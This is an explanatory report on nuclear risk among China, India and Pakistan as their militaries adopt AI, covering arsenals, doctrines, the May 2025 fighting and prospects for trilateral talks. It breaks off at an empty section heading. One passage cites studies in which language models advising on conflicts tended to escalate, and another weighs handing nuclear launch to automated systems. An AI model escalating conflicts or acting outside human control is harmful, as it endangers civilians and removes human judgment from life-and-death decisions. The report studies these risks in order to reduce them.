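# Talks among India, Pakistan and China on the nuclear risks of military AI: obstacles and precedents

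## Who are the three nuclear-armed neighbours, and what would they talk about?

China, India and Pakistan are neighbours, and all three have nuclear weapons. China first tested one in 1964. India exploded a device in 1974, which it called peaceful, and both India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. Only China is legally a nuclear-weapon state under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which limits that status to countries that had exploded a device before 1967. India and Pakistan never signed the treaty and so have no obligations under it, as Thakur, Shetty and Sidhu note in *Introduction* (2022), the opening article of a journal issue on the three countries. All three armed forces are now adopting artificial intelligence, and some analysts want the three governments to hold joint talks on how this affects the risk of nuclear war.

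India has unsettled borders with both Pakistan and China. The Line of Control, a military boundary, divides Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, and the two countries fought their most serious conflict in decades in May 2025. India and China have never agreed where their Himalayan border runs, and in 2020 their soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan valley. About 20 Indians and an unknown number of Chinese died in the fighting.

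### Arsenals, doctrines and command

None of the three governments publishes the size of its arsenal. Outside analysts estimate it from the missiles and launchers they can see and the plutonium and enriched uranium each state has probably made. The warhead figures below come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The rest are in storage and would need some preparation before use.

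| | China | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads, January 2026 | about 620 | about 190 | about 170 |
| Of these, deployed | perhaps 34 | perhaps 12 | none |
| Policy on first use | No first use, since 1964 | No first use, since 1998, with an exception for chemical and biological attack | No such pledge |
| Who authorises use | The top political leadership, through the Central Military Commission | The Nuclear Command Authority, under the prime minister | The National Command Authority, under the prime minister |
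| Warheads apart from missiles in peacetime? | Nearly all | Most, with a possible exception on one submarine | Apparently all |

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US research group, also puts China at 620 and India at 190, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because Kristensen and Korda lead the FAS estimates too. Both totals include warheads for missiles that are not yet in service. About 30 of India's 190 are for missiles still in production, according to Telangana Today's *India’s nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads* (2026). In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) could match the Pentagon's figure of just over 600 for China only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos. The order of the three countries is not in doubt, nor is the growth of China's arsenal, which the Pentagon expects to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030.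 By comparison, the United States has about 3,700 usable warheads and Russia about 4,400.

The three states hold nuclear weapons for different purposes. India's are meant for retaliation after an attack, so its planners care most that enough of them survive one. Pakistan faces a stronger Indian army and air force and relies on nuclear weapons to deter a conventional invasion as well as a nuclear strike. It calls this "full-spectrum deterrence", and its arsenal ranges from short-range battlefield missiles to missiles that can travel 2,750 kilometres, far enough to reach all of India. China long kept only a small retaliatory force. In *Southern Asia 26 Years After the Nuclear Tests Review*, a survey of the region, the Indian analyst Sethi (2024) judges that only India has kept to the minimum deterrence with which all three began. Pakistani scholars dispute that Pakistan has abandoned it.

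Command arrangements differ as well. A July 2026 article in South Asian Voices, a website of the Stimson Center in Washington, uses a classification by the political scientists Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver. In an "assertive" system, political leaders keep tight control throughout a crisis, often by storing warheads apart from missiles. Arceneaux and Feaver put China and India in this class. Pakistan has a "conditional" system, in which the centre holds control in peacetime but, early in a crisis, gives military units the ability to launch. The third type, "delegative", gives officers in the field that ability at all times.

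### The 2026 debate about readiness

A state that keeps its warheads in separate storage cannot launch within minutes of a false alarm, because it must first bring them out of a depot, and the other side may see the preparations. Separate storage also makes a no-first-use pledge easier to believe. In Business Standard's *What China's nuclear turn means for India* (2026), Ashok Kantha describes the old balance between India and China: "Survivability, not speed, was the guarantee." He thinks that balance is now weakening.

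The SIPRI figures for January 2026 prompted much of the discussion because they were the first to show India with deployed warheads. The estimate is about 12, on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols. Kristensen and Korda infer it from India's recent moves to keep missiles in sealed canisters, ready to fire, and to send submarines on deterrence patrols. They attach "considerable uncertainty" to the number, and the Indian government has not acknowledged it, according to IMPRI's *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*. Indian media reported that a third ballistic missile submarine, INS Aridhaman, entered service on April 3, 2026. The government made no formal announcement, though the defence minister hailed the boat by name that day, according to Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026). A navy needs roughly three boats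 to keep one at sea all the time.

The evidence is mixed on whether China keeps nuclear warheads on its missiles in peacetime. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos, and it describes a strategy of "early warning counterstrike", in which China would launch after detecting an attack but before the incoming warheads landed. No public evidence shows that the silo missiles carry nuclear warheads. SIPRI's figure of 34 deployed warheads rests partly on US intelligence reports and on private remarks by US officials about Chinese submarines. Kristensen and Korda's team, writing for FAS, sound more doubtful. They have no confirmation that the submarines carry warheads, and they think Xi Jinping's purge of senior officers, including leaders of the missile force, makes it unlikely that the military would be given warheads in normal times. China's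 government most recently reaffirmed its policy of no first use in a white paper of November 2025.

If the estimates are right, the old classification of command systems no longer quite fits. A submarine on patrol cannot fetch its warheads from a depot, so its crew must have at least the physical means to launch, even if an electronic lock still requires a code from the political leadership. South Asian Voices proposes a new category, in which leaders keep firm control overall but loosen it for a few units, though the case for it depends on the same estimates. The article suggests that Islamabad may feel pressed to delegate launch ability in peacetime too, but this is even more speculative, and nobody has reported that Pakistan has done so.

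### The strategic chain

Analysts describe these arsenals as part of a strategic chain, in which US forces affect China's choices, China's affect India's, and India's affect Pakistan's. The phrase was the title of a Brookings Institution report, and later projects have built on that report, including one that Toda Peace Institute (2022) described.

Missile defence shows how one country's weapons can lead others to build more. The United States has built interceptors to shoot down incoming warheads, along with precise conventional missiles that could destroy launchers on the ground. A country with a small arsenal may fear that a first strike could destroy most of its missiles and that the interceptors could stop the rest. Sethi reports that some experts explain China's build-up this way, since with more silos and warheads, more would survive and get through. But India cannot assume that missiles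 China built with the United States in mind will never be used against it. It has developed the Agni-V, which can fly about 5,000 kilometres and which it tested with multiple warheads in March 2024, and it has put missiles on submarines, where they are hard to find. Pakistan then faces an India whose weapons are better protected and quicker to use. It is working on the Ababeel, a medium-range missile meant to carry several warheads, and plans to put a nuclear cruise missile on its diesel-electric submarines.

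Some links in this chain are weaker than others. Other experts whom Sethi cites see China's expansion as a bid for recognition as a great power, which would continue even if the United States scrapped its interceptors. Pakistan would fear India's conventional forces even if China had no warheads. Its stockpile also stayed at about 170 warheads during 2025 while India's and China's both rose, so increases elsewhere in the chain do not automatically lead Pakistan to build more. Still, the chain explains much of the interest in three-way talks, because India is unlikely to accept limits agreed with Pakistan alone while it is arming against China. The same reasoning suggests including the United States, which is one reason for the argument over who should attend.

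### The terms, and what a dialogue would cover

Military AI means machine-learning systems that armed forces use, such as a program that searches satellite images for missile launchers. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send the orders. The Pentagon says China's early-warning satellites, which are part of its NC3, can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

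Every nuclear-armed state keeps secret how much AI it uses in NC3. Kristensen and Korda are sure that AI now contributes to many of these systems. They report an assumption that it mainly does supporting work, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and that it is not used for targeting, launch authority or advice in a crisis. That may well be correct, but the governments in Delhi and Islamabad have no regular official channel for asking whether it is true of their neighbours.

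Three further terms describe what governments can do about such risks. Risk reduction makes accidental, mistaken or unintended war less likely without limiting the number of weapons. India and Pakistan signed a risk reduction agreement in 2007, on accidents relating to nuclear weapons. A confidence-building measure (CBM) is an agreed practice that lowers the chance of misreading the other side. Under a 2005 agreement, India and Pakistan tell each other before they test a ballistic missile. Many CBMs are also risk reduction measures. Arms control sets limits on weapons or their use, usually with some way of checking compliance. One example is New START, which capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia until it expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

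Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks involve only officials. At the India-China Strategic Dialogue in New Delhi in February 2026, for example, senior diplomats discussed the border, trade, visas and air services, according to New Kerala's *India-China Strategic Dialogue Focuses on Border Peace, Bilateral Progress* (2026). Track 1.5 talks include both officials and outside experts. BASIC's *Exploring Nuclear Risk Reduction Pathways in Southern Asia through Nuclear Responsibilities* (2023) describes one such meeting, with participants from eight countries, including India and Pakistan but not China. Track 2 talks are for unofficial experts, who can propose ideas without committing anyone to them. The project led by Thakur and two colleagues brought specialists from all three countries together online in February 2022, then gathered its experts at a conference in Nepal that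 November.

In a dialogue on AI and nuclear risk, the three states would discuss dangers rather than negotiate a treaty on warhead numbers. Each might explain which steps before a nuclear decision it reserves for people, or how it would check a software-generated warning. They could also discuss what to do if an AI system disrupted one state's command network and nobody could immediately tell whether another government had ordered it. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts have recently worked on this last problem for their own countries.

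The three states have good reasons to leave warhead numbers out of their talks. In the SIPRI policy brief *Enhancing South Asian Nuclear Dialogues*, Topychkanov (2021) observes that a state with a limited arsenal is somewhat safer if it stays vague about it, since an enemy who knew exactly what was there could plan to destroy it. Thakur and colleagues add that counting warheads misses much of what now worries these states, including cyber weapons, dual-use satellites and autonomous systems. Talks about risk can begin without any state revealing how many weapons it has or where they are. But such talks also achieve less, because a state may describe its safeguards sincerely and still go on building missiles.

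### Where things stand in December 2026

There is no public sign that the three governments hold, or have agreed to start, official three-way talks on nuclear weapons or military AI. In 2021 Topychkanov found no continuing official nuclear dialogue between any two of them, and thought official three-way negotiations unlikely. Sethi described the same lack of strategic dialogue in November 2024.

Unofficial interest is easier to find. At the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, a security conference that China hosted in September 2026, Indian experts spoke in favour of working with China on AI governance, according to *Indian experts highlight AI, maritime cooperation with China* (2026). The article appeared in People's Daily Online, a Chinese state outlet with an interest in reporting good relations. One of the experts, Sujan Chinoy, warned that AI shortens the time for decisions and called for global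 norms, according to an Indian news agency report that Deccan Chronicle published as *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026). The experts' remarks do not commit the Indian government.

China also does not avoid official talks on AI or three-way meetings in general. In September 2026, the United States said that it and China had agreed to launch a dialogue on superintelligent AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). China has also convened a trilateral with Pakistan and Bangladesh, which first met in Kunming (ThePrint). China, India and Pakistan all belong to a regional body, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which India and Pakistan joined in 2017. It gave Indian and Chinese ministers a place to meet in Moscow during the border crisis of September 2020, although managing nuclear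 relations among its members may never have been part of the reason for admitting India and Pakistan.

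## How could military AI turn an incident among them into nuclear escalation?

No public evidence shows that China, India or Pakistan has handed a nuclear launch decision to AI. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, writes that AI is "not yet running nuclear launch systems" in the region, and that neither India nor Pakistan has shown support for letting machines decide. The danger that Khan and others describe begins with conventional forces. Software that finds targets, sorts radar tracks or steers drones could make a border clash move faster, or look worse, than either government intended, and frightened human leaders would then decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

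### What the three forces field

Most public detail about these systems comes from procurement notices, technical journals and company publicity. Saalman (2026) surveyed such material alongside official documents for SIPRI in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*. She found that the Chinese and Indian governments publish a good deal about AI but very little that connects it with nuclear weapons.

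China's arms control white paper of November 2025 lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities of its nuclear force, but Saalman can only infer what AI contributes to them. Specific technical projects are better documented. In 2020 the Chinese military ordered software to analyse geospatial data and an AI platform to warn of cyber attacks. The air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on their way to a target. In 2022 China equipped an observation satellite, Jilin-1, with AI that reportedly identifies small objects with 95 per cent precision. The evidence about nuclear missiles is weaker. Saalman's summary lists the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile, among the systems into which China has built AI functions, but in her chapter on China she writes only that AI "would"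 help it hit moving ships. She found no discussion of AI that mentioned China's submarine-launched missiles.

Indian officials mostly discuss AI for guarding borders and fighting terrorism. A 2022 report on military AI from the Department of Defence Production does not contain the word "nuclear". The closest official link between AI and nuclear weapons came in February 2025, when the director of India's missile laboratory said it uses AI to streamline production of missiles, including the nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi. This use does not affect launch or targeting decisions. Trade reports say India's Rafale fighters, which can carry nuclear weapons, have a French image processor up to 100 times faster than earlier models. For conventional forces, Khan lists automated air-defence networks, AI-assisted surveillance and counter-drone systems.

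Pakistan has published the least, and outside analysts largely rely on its announcements. Its air force has AI research centres. Khan links to a 2020 news report about one, and South Asian Voices says a centre for AI and computing opened in 2022. In February 2026 the air force held an exercise called Golden Eagle. According to Radio Pakistan's *PAF conducts Exercise Golden Eagle in Southern Command* (2026), crewed aircraft operated with armed drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target. The exercise also included cyber and electronic attacks, and a single centre in Islamabad commanded it. The state broadcaster calls all this "AI-enabled" but names no task that AI performed.

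### Less time to decide

Once a missile is launched, the time leaders have to respond depends on how far it must travel. Over short ranges, a ballistic missile on its most efficient path flies for about √(2D/g) seconds, where D is the distance in metres and g is gravitational acceleration (9.8 m/s²). Over longer ranges, the Earth's curvature increases the flight time. The table uses this calculation to estimate flight times for the distances between capitals, an illustrative launch point 2,000 km away, and the range of India's Prithvi II as given in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026).

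| Path | Distance | Approximate flight time |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan, Prithvi II at full range | 350 km | 4½ minutes |
| India–Pakistan, between New Delhi and Islamabad | 690 km | 6½ minutes |
| India–China, from a launcher 2,000 km away | 2,000 km | 12 minutes |
| India–China, between New Delhi and Beijing | 3,800 km | 17 minutes |

These are estimates, since a real missile needs extra time to gather speed and one on a deliberately flattened path could arrive sooner. The Pentagon estimates that a warning from China's satellites takes up to four minutes to reach a command centre. If warnings took that long, leaders would have about 13 minutes left on the Beijing–New Delhi path and two or three between New Delhi and Islamabad.

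How much this matters depends on each country's doctrine. India's is retaliatory, so it does not have to decide while the missile is flying. China would have to if it launched on warning. Pakistan may fear that an Indian attack would destroy its weapons or cut off its commanders before it could respond.

Military AI mainly affects the conventional fighting that would come before any nuclear use. Suppose one army adopts software that identifies targets from sensor data within minutes. Its neighbour expects to lose radars and gun batteries sooner, so it lets local commanders fire back earlier or automates part of the response. Another exchange of fire may then begin and end before either prime minister knows what was hit in the previous one.

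The US war with Iran gives some idea of how fast AI-assisted strikes can proceed. According to South Asian Voices, American forces, reportedly using AI to help plan strikes, hit 2,000 targets in the first four days, while the campaign against Islamic State took about six months to hit as many. Military planners elsewhere will have noticed this 45-fold difference in pace, though software cannot explain all of it because the two campaigns had different aims and forces.

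Commanders may also ask a language model what to do next. India's army said in October 2025 that it would have a military language model working within six months, and Chinese military researchers have connected an experimental system to the commercial models Ernie Bot and Spark. Saalman cites research, including a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which language models tended to escalate. One proposed reason is that their training text covers how conflicts escalate more than how they de-escalate. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the findings justify testing current ones but don't reliably predict how they would behave.

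### Tracking mobile missiles

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons or nuclear command system to prevent or weaken retaliation. Missiles on trucks are hard to attack because crews can move and hide them. Satellites and drones now collect more images than people can examine, and pattern-recognition software can search those images for launchers.

In a 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which Saalman summarises, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argue that such software can do harm without finding every launcher, if it makes a government doubt that its retaliation would get through. That government may then feel pressure to strike first. It may also try to blind the other side's sensors or feed them false images, which makes it more likely that someone misreads the situation.

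Precautions could be as dangerous as an actual plan to attack. During a crisis, Pakistan might come to believe that India can find its mobile missiles, and so move them out of their garrisons and fit their warheads. Indian sensors could detect the movement, and India might mistake it for preparation to launch. If India then readied its own forces, it would seem to confirm Pakistan's fears. If Arceneaux and Feaver are right that Pakistan gives units the ability to launch early on in a crisis, more Pakistani officers would by then be able to fire the missiles.

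Something similar happened in February 2019, though AI had no known role. After India bombed a site inside Pakistan and Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, Pakistan's foreign secretary told Western ambassadors that India had moved missiles closer to the border, according to Sood. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, heard from Indian officials that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack. Pakistan's army chief told another American official that India had been the first to deploy nuclear weapons. Pompeo later said that it took US diplomats a few hours to convince each government that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration but accepts that both countries raised nuclear fears with Washington.

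The 2019 alarm also illustrates entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share bases, missiles, sensors or communications. India's Prithvi missile family includes nuclear and conventional versions. By 2019 the shortest-range version carried only conventional warheads, but someone watching a launcher move could not be sure whether it was nuclear or conventional. The problem is worse close to the border, where Pakistan would have to use its Nasr, a nuclear missile with a range of 70 km. South Asian Voices points out that rocket, artillery and missile units can have similar signatures. Software searching for conventional artillery might therefore mistake a nuclear launcher for it, and Pakistan could interpret a strike on that launcher as the start of a counterforce campaign.

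A real disarming strike would still be extremely hard. An Indian general has said the army's software is 94 per cent accurate at locating guns and missile units near the border. Suppose, generously, that an attacker had a 94 per cent chance of finding each launcher, independently of the others, and destroyed every one it found. Its chance of destroying all of them would be 0.94³⁰, or about 16 per cent, against 30 launchers and about 5 per cent against 50. Those odds should discourage any planner in Delhi, but they may not reassure a planner in Islamabad, who would expect to have only about two of the 30 launchers left.

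### A false alarm in air defence

Automation bias is the tendency of operators to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In air defence, software might label a radar track as an incoming missile when it is really an airliner, a decoy or a signal faked by the enemy. The operator has seconds to respond and has seen the software get it right for months, so the battery fires. Across the border, this looks like an unprovoked attack. A hurried human check may add little. Israeli personnel reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender, according to South Asian Voices. Even when the software correctly identifies a missile, the launch may not be an attack. In 2022, India fired a BrahMos missile into Pakistan by accident.

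Very accurate software would still produce mostly false warnings, because real attacks are so rare. The following numbers are invented for illustration. An air-defence network examines 1,000 tracks a day. Its software mistakes 0.1 per cent of harmless tracks for an attack and recognises 99 per cent of real attacks, of which there is one in ten years. In that time the network examines 3.65 million tracks and raises about 3,650 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

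0.99 / (0.99 + 3,650) ≈ 0.00027,

or about 1 in 3,700. Making the software ten times less prone to false alarms would improve this only to about 1 in 370.

A second sensor helps much more if its errors are unrelated to the first's. With the same error rates, both sensors would wrongly report an attack on the same track fewer than four times in the decade, and about one joint alarm in five would be real. But a faked signal or a swarm of drones that fools one radar may well fool the other.

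An alarm is more likely to be true during a war. If one of the day's 1,000 tracks is a real attack, an alarm is about as likely to be true as false. An operator who learned in peacetime to ignore alarms would then be wrong about as often as one who believes them all. Almost every real missile in such a war would also be conventional, and radar cannot show what a warhead contains.

### Drones, cyber attacks and forged messages

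Drones often cross the India-Pakistan border, and it is not always clear who sent them. Each army knows many of the types the other flies, such as India's Israeli-made Herons and Pakistan's Turkish Bayraktars, but Khan worries that launch sites may be hidden or on contested ground, and that armed groups use drones too. AI makes tracing harder because a drone that steers itself needs no radio link leading back to an operator. If a drone killed soldiers in Kashmir, India might blame Pakistan and retaliate while air defences on both sides were already firing automatically. Investigators might later find that a militant group had launched the drone. Most drone incidents end without escalating, but Khan sees a different danger in this, because it has made retaliation seem low-risk.

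Cyber operations in a conventional conflict could reach nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems without either side intending it. One side might break into a communications network to disable air defences, unaware that the network also carries nuclear orders or early-warning data. The other side would know only that someone had broken into its command system. AI makes it faster to find weaknesses and forge data, so leaders may have less time to work out what the intruder wants. They could also come to distrust the data from their own systems. Saalman cites a Chinese expert, Lu Chuanying, who warns that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would make people doubt the systems' decisions in an emergency.

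Some evidence comes from wargames that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with military officers, officials and academics from around the world, as described in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). Many players who could exploit a weakness in the opponent's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) chose to do so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. These percentages do not carry over to real governments, because players in a game do not face the consequences, but the players' readiness to use the exploit is harder to dismiss.

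Fabricated video could add to the pressure from outside the chain of command. A convincing clip of a general announcing a nuclear alert, or of an attack that never happened, might spread before anyone could deny it. The other government might raise its readiness as a precaution, and real troop movements would then make the clip look true. A forged order to a military unit would face more obstacles, since nuclear weapons normally need a code to unlock them. But South Asian Voices reports that, according to Arceneaux and Feaver, technical teams at Pakistani nuclear bases can bypass that lock in a crisis. An order to disperse missiles might need no code at all, and dispersal alone could start the cycle of alarm that mobile missiles make possible.

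### The fighting of May 2025

Several of these conditions occurred together in May 2025. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which called the attack an Indian false-flag operation. Early on 7 May India struck what it described as nine terrorist sites, then told Pakistan's military that its strikes were over unless Pakistan escalated. Over the next three nights both sides used drones and long-range missiles while their aircraft stayed in their own airspace. Pakistan attacked Indian air bases on the night of 9 May, and India admitted limited damage at four. India hit airfields across Pakistan the next morning, and a ceasefire took effect at five that afternoon.

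The Indian army has acknowledged using AI during the fighting. Lieutenant General Rajiv Kumar Sahni, who ran its information systems at the time, described the systems at a briefing that October. Software combined 26 years of data on Pakistani forces with live feeds, and about 23 applications together gave commanders a picture of the battlefield. According to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation*, Sahni said that this was 94 per cent accurate in showing where "a gun or missile unit" would be. Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025) gives a figure of "over 90 per cent" for tracking Pakistani sensors and the units they belong to. Neither outlet explains how the army measured accuracy or whether anyone outside it checked. Sahni also said that a human remained in the loop throughout, but this does not establish how long that person had to decide.

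The most worrying strikes were on Pakistani air bases. India hit Nur Khan, near Islamabad, at about 2.30 in the morning on 10 May, according to *Military notes of Indo-Pak conflict*, a Pakistani account in The Express Tribune. BusinessWorld reported that the base is just over a mile from the military body responsible for nuclear planning. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* cites New York Times reporting that top US officials became particularly concerned after this strike. SIPRI later wrote that India had attacked air and missile bases "likely to have nuclear-related roles", as quoted in The Tribune. None of this establishes that India was aiming at nuclear forces or hit any nuclear weapons. Christopher Clary, an American political scientist, told Reuters that Pakistan may have seen the Nur Khan strike as more dangerous than India meant it to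 be.

Pakistan's use of its National Command Authority is also disputed. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif called for a meeting after the Indian strikes, according to South Asian Voices. Sood writes that by 9 May Washington had picked up reports of a planned meeting, and that Pakistan's defence minister said on 10 May that none had taken place. Sood also writes that Vice President Vance warned Prime Minister Modi of "dramatic escalation" on the evening of 9 May, Indian time. If the published times are right, that was hours before India hit Nur Khan, so the strike cannot have prompted the warning. Publicising a meeting can itself be a signal, even if the meeting never happens, because it reminds India of Pakistan's nuclear weapons and alarms Washington.

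The two governments disagree about much else. Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian aircraft on the first night, and India rejected the figure. Sood counts nine airfields that India struck. A year later, an Indian air marshal claimed that India had struck 11 and destroyed 13 Pakistani aircraft, according to The Statesman's *Operation Sindoor*. Pakistan's foreign minister said that the attack on Nur Khan left Pakistan no option but to retaliate. Yet The Express Tribune reports that Pakistan's military spokesman had already refused calls for de-escalation on 9 May because Pakistan was planning to retaliate. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) found that unprecedented amounts of false information still obscured what had happened.

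Experts also differ on how close the fighting came to nuclear use. Matt Korda of SIPRI said that strikes on nuclear-related sites, together with disinformation from third parties, "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis", ThePrint reported. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, stresses that neither side made nuclear threats and that, apart from the reported meeting, nuclear gestures were largely absent. They can both be right, since leaders who mean to be careful can still strike a nuclear-related site by mistake.

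AI's part in the danger looks small on present evidence. Sahni described the army's software, but the air force carried out the strikes on the airfields, and no public evidence links AI to the choice of Nur Khan as a target. The Free Press Journal reports that SIPRI called this the first time cyber operations had accompanied fighting between the two countries, but that does not mean anyone broke into nuclear command, control and communications systems. The strikes, made with cruise missiles and guided bombs, frightened Washington with no known help from AI. The concern about AI is that a future crisis could include all the same elements and leave less time to sort them out.

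### Why India and China are a different case

Missiles take longer to fly between India and China, and both countries pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Sood adds that neither has much reason to make nuclear threats over remote mountain territory, and that neither has used nuclear rhetoric since their 2020 clashes. India has responded to the clashes by strengthening its conventional forces along the border. Sahni said that India's new tools are for use on all its borders, and an AI error on this one could still get soldiers killed. But more would have to go wrong before either government considered using nuclear weapons.

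A war between India and Pakistan could also involve China in another way. China reportedly gave Pakistan live data on Indian forces and technical support on the ground in May 2025, according to South Asian Voices. If Chinese satellites and software helped Pakistan choose targets in a future war, India might try to jam them or break into the networks behind them. Beijing would then have to judge whether India was interfering only with help to Pakistan or also with systems that China's nuclear forces use. Nobody has reported such an incident, but India and Pakistan would find it hard to resolve one by themselves.

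### Could AI make them safer?

Some Chinese and Western authors think that AI could reduce the danger. Chen and Zhu, who also describe the fear of counterforce, argue that better reconnaissance would give leaders more credible information when governments do not trust each other. They add that a state can protect its ability to retaliate by hardening its missile silos. In 2022, Zhang Dongdong suggested that AI could make early warning more reliable and help check compliance with arms control agreements. Schwartz and Horowitz review Western authors who argue that software can process far more sensor data than people can, so it might catch a false alarm that a tired operator would miss, or detect a real attack early enough to give leaders more time.

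The alarm of 2019 shows why this is plausible. If each government had been able to see that the other's nuclear forces were staying put, it might not have needed American diplomats to say so. But the satellite and software that show a launcher in its garrison can also be used to target it. Better sensing is most likely to stabilise a rivalry in which both sides can survive a first strike, because then neither loses much by being seen.

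The optimists' case is also weakened by the lack of any real nuclear missile attacks on which to train a warning system. Developers must rely heavily on simulations and on tests of other missiles, and a system that does very well on those might still fail on an unfamiliar kind of attack or deception. The case that AI makes people safer is stronger when it helps them compare independent sensors than when it gives them a verdict faster.

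Nearly all the scholars in this debate, including the relative optimists, see substantial risk in removing people from decisions on nuclear use. A government might still do so to make its threats more believable. An opponent may doubt that a leader would order a suicidal attack, but a machine set to launch would not need that order. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. They saw a vague warning first, then explicit nuclear threats in which either Vladimir Putin or an automated system would control the launch.

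In a survey of 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points and of an accidental launch by about 13 points, compared with an explicit threat under Putin's control. A second survey, of about 1,060 people, used milder wording. Respondents again found automated threats more believable but, unlike in the first survey, the threats did not make them significantly more willing to back down.

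The third experiment, with 117 members of Parliament, matters more because politicians would make the decision. The MPs saw no meaningful difference in the chance of nuclear use, putting it at 39.1 per cent under the automated threat and 38.5 per cent under the non-automated one. But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing Russia's line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain about a machine, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to one.

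The British MPs were responding to an invented Russian threat, and leaders in Delhi, Islamabad or Beijing might respond differently. Of the three governments, Pakistan relies most on the threat of using nuclear weapons first, so it is the most likely to see some appeal in letting a machine decide whether to launch. But the MPs' answers suggest that doing so would add little to the credibility of Pakistan's threat, and the machine could still launch by mistake.

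## Why do the three governments disagree about who threatens whom and who should attend?

Pakistan plans its defence against India, India against both Pakistan and China, and China mainly against the United States. The three governments therefore disagree about who should attend. Pakistan would hold talks with India alone. India sees little point in accepting limits that do not apply to China. China regards nuclear danger in South Asia as a problem for India and Pakistan.

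### How Pakistan sees it

Pakistani officials name only India as an enemy. In *The China–India–Pakistan Nuclear Triangle*, Bashir (2022), a former Pakistani foreign secretary, calls his country's nuclear programme "India-specific". He concludes that if India is the only reason for Pakistan's weapons, the two countries could agree on mutual restraint without anyone else. He blames American arms sales to India for upsetting the balance between India and Pakistan. He says China has helped Pakistan in every field and has always advised it to get on better with India.

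Pakistanis also doubt that India would keep its no-first-use pledge in a war. Mazhar Jamil, a retired general who advises Pakistan's National Command Authority, questioned the pledge at a London seminar in October 2026 (Dunya News, *NCA adviser says India's policies threaten strategic stability in South Asia*, 2026). Former Indian officials have talked of a disarming first strike, according to Akram's *Deterrence dynamics in South Asia* (2026).

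Akram, a former ambassador, also argues that the dozen warheads SIPRI thinks India has deployed must be meant for Pakistan, because India could not risk a confrontation with a country as strong as China. This argument is weak, since a country with a much stronger neighbour has good reason to want weapons that would survive an attack. The range of India's missiles is better evidence for his view. According to *Managing the China, India and Pakistan Nuclear Trilemma* (Sood 2022), India's only ballistic missile submarine in 2022 carried missiles with a range of 700 kilometres. From the Bay of Bengal they could not have reached a major Chinese city, though India was already developing a longer-range missile.

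### How India sees it

India justified its 1998 nuclear tests by pointing to China. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton about "an overt nuclear weapon state on our borders", which had attacked India in 1962 and had since helped another neighbour acquire nuclear weapons. Sood, who quotes the letter, says China actively assisted Pakistan's nuclear weapons and ballistic missile programmes.

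In Business Standard, Ashok Kantha, a former Indian ambassador to Beijing, compares India's arsenal with those of China and Pakistan combined. By SIPRI's figures, India has 190 warheads and the other two have 790 between them. Although India does not need to match that total to retaliate, a larger combined arsenal could destroy more of India's weapons in a first strike, and India might have to keep some warheads in reserve against one neighbour while fighting the other.

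India also complains that Pakistan shelters behind its nuclear weapons while militants attack India. At the United Nations in October 2026, the Indian diplomat Anmol Sher Singh Bedi described a recurring pattern of provocation, denial and then appeals for restraint, according to The New Indian Express' *India slams Pakistan at UN* (2026). He accepted that concerns about escalation were legitimate but argued that Pakistan's reliance on a "nuclear overhang" makes escalation more likely. Pakistan denies sponsoring the attacks and accuses India of backing insurgents inside Pakistan.

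*Reinvigorating South Asian Nuclear Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures* (Saalman and Topychkanov, 2021) describes SIPRI workshops with specialists from five countries, where Indian experts pressed for including China and complained that foreigners look too narrowly at India and Pakistan. Several of them thought that many confidence-building measures had little long-term chance without China. In practice India has been more flexible, and its agreements of 2005 and 2007 were with Pakistan alone. Neither reduced the forces India could use against China. India's objection to leaving China out is therefore strongest for arms control and much weaker for risk reduction, which is what talks on military AI would mostly involve.

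### How China sees it

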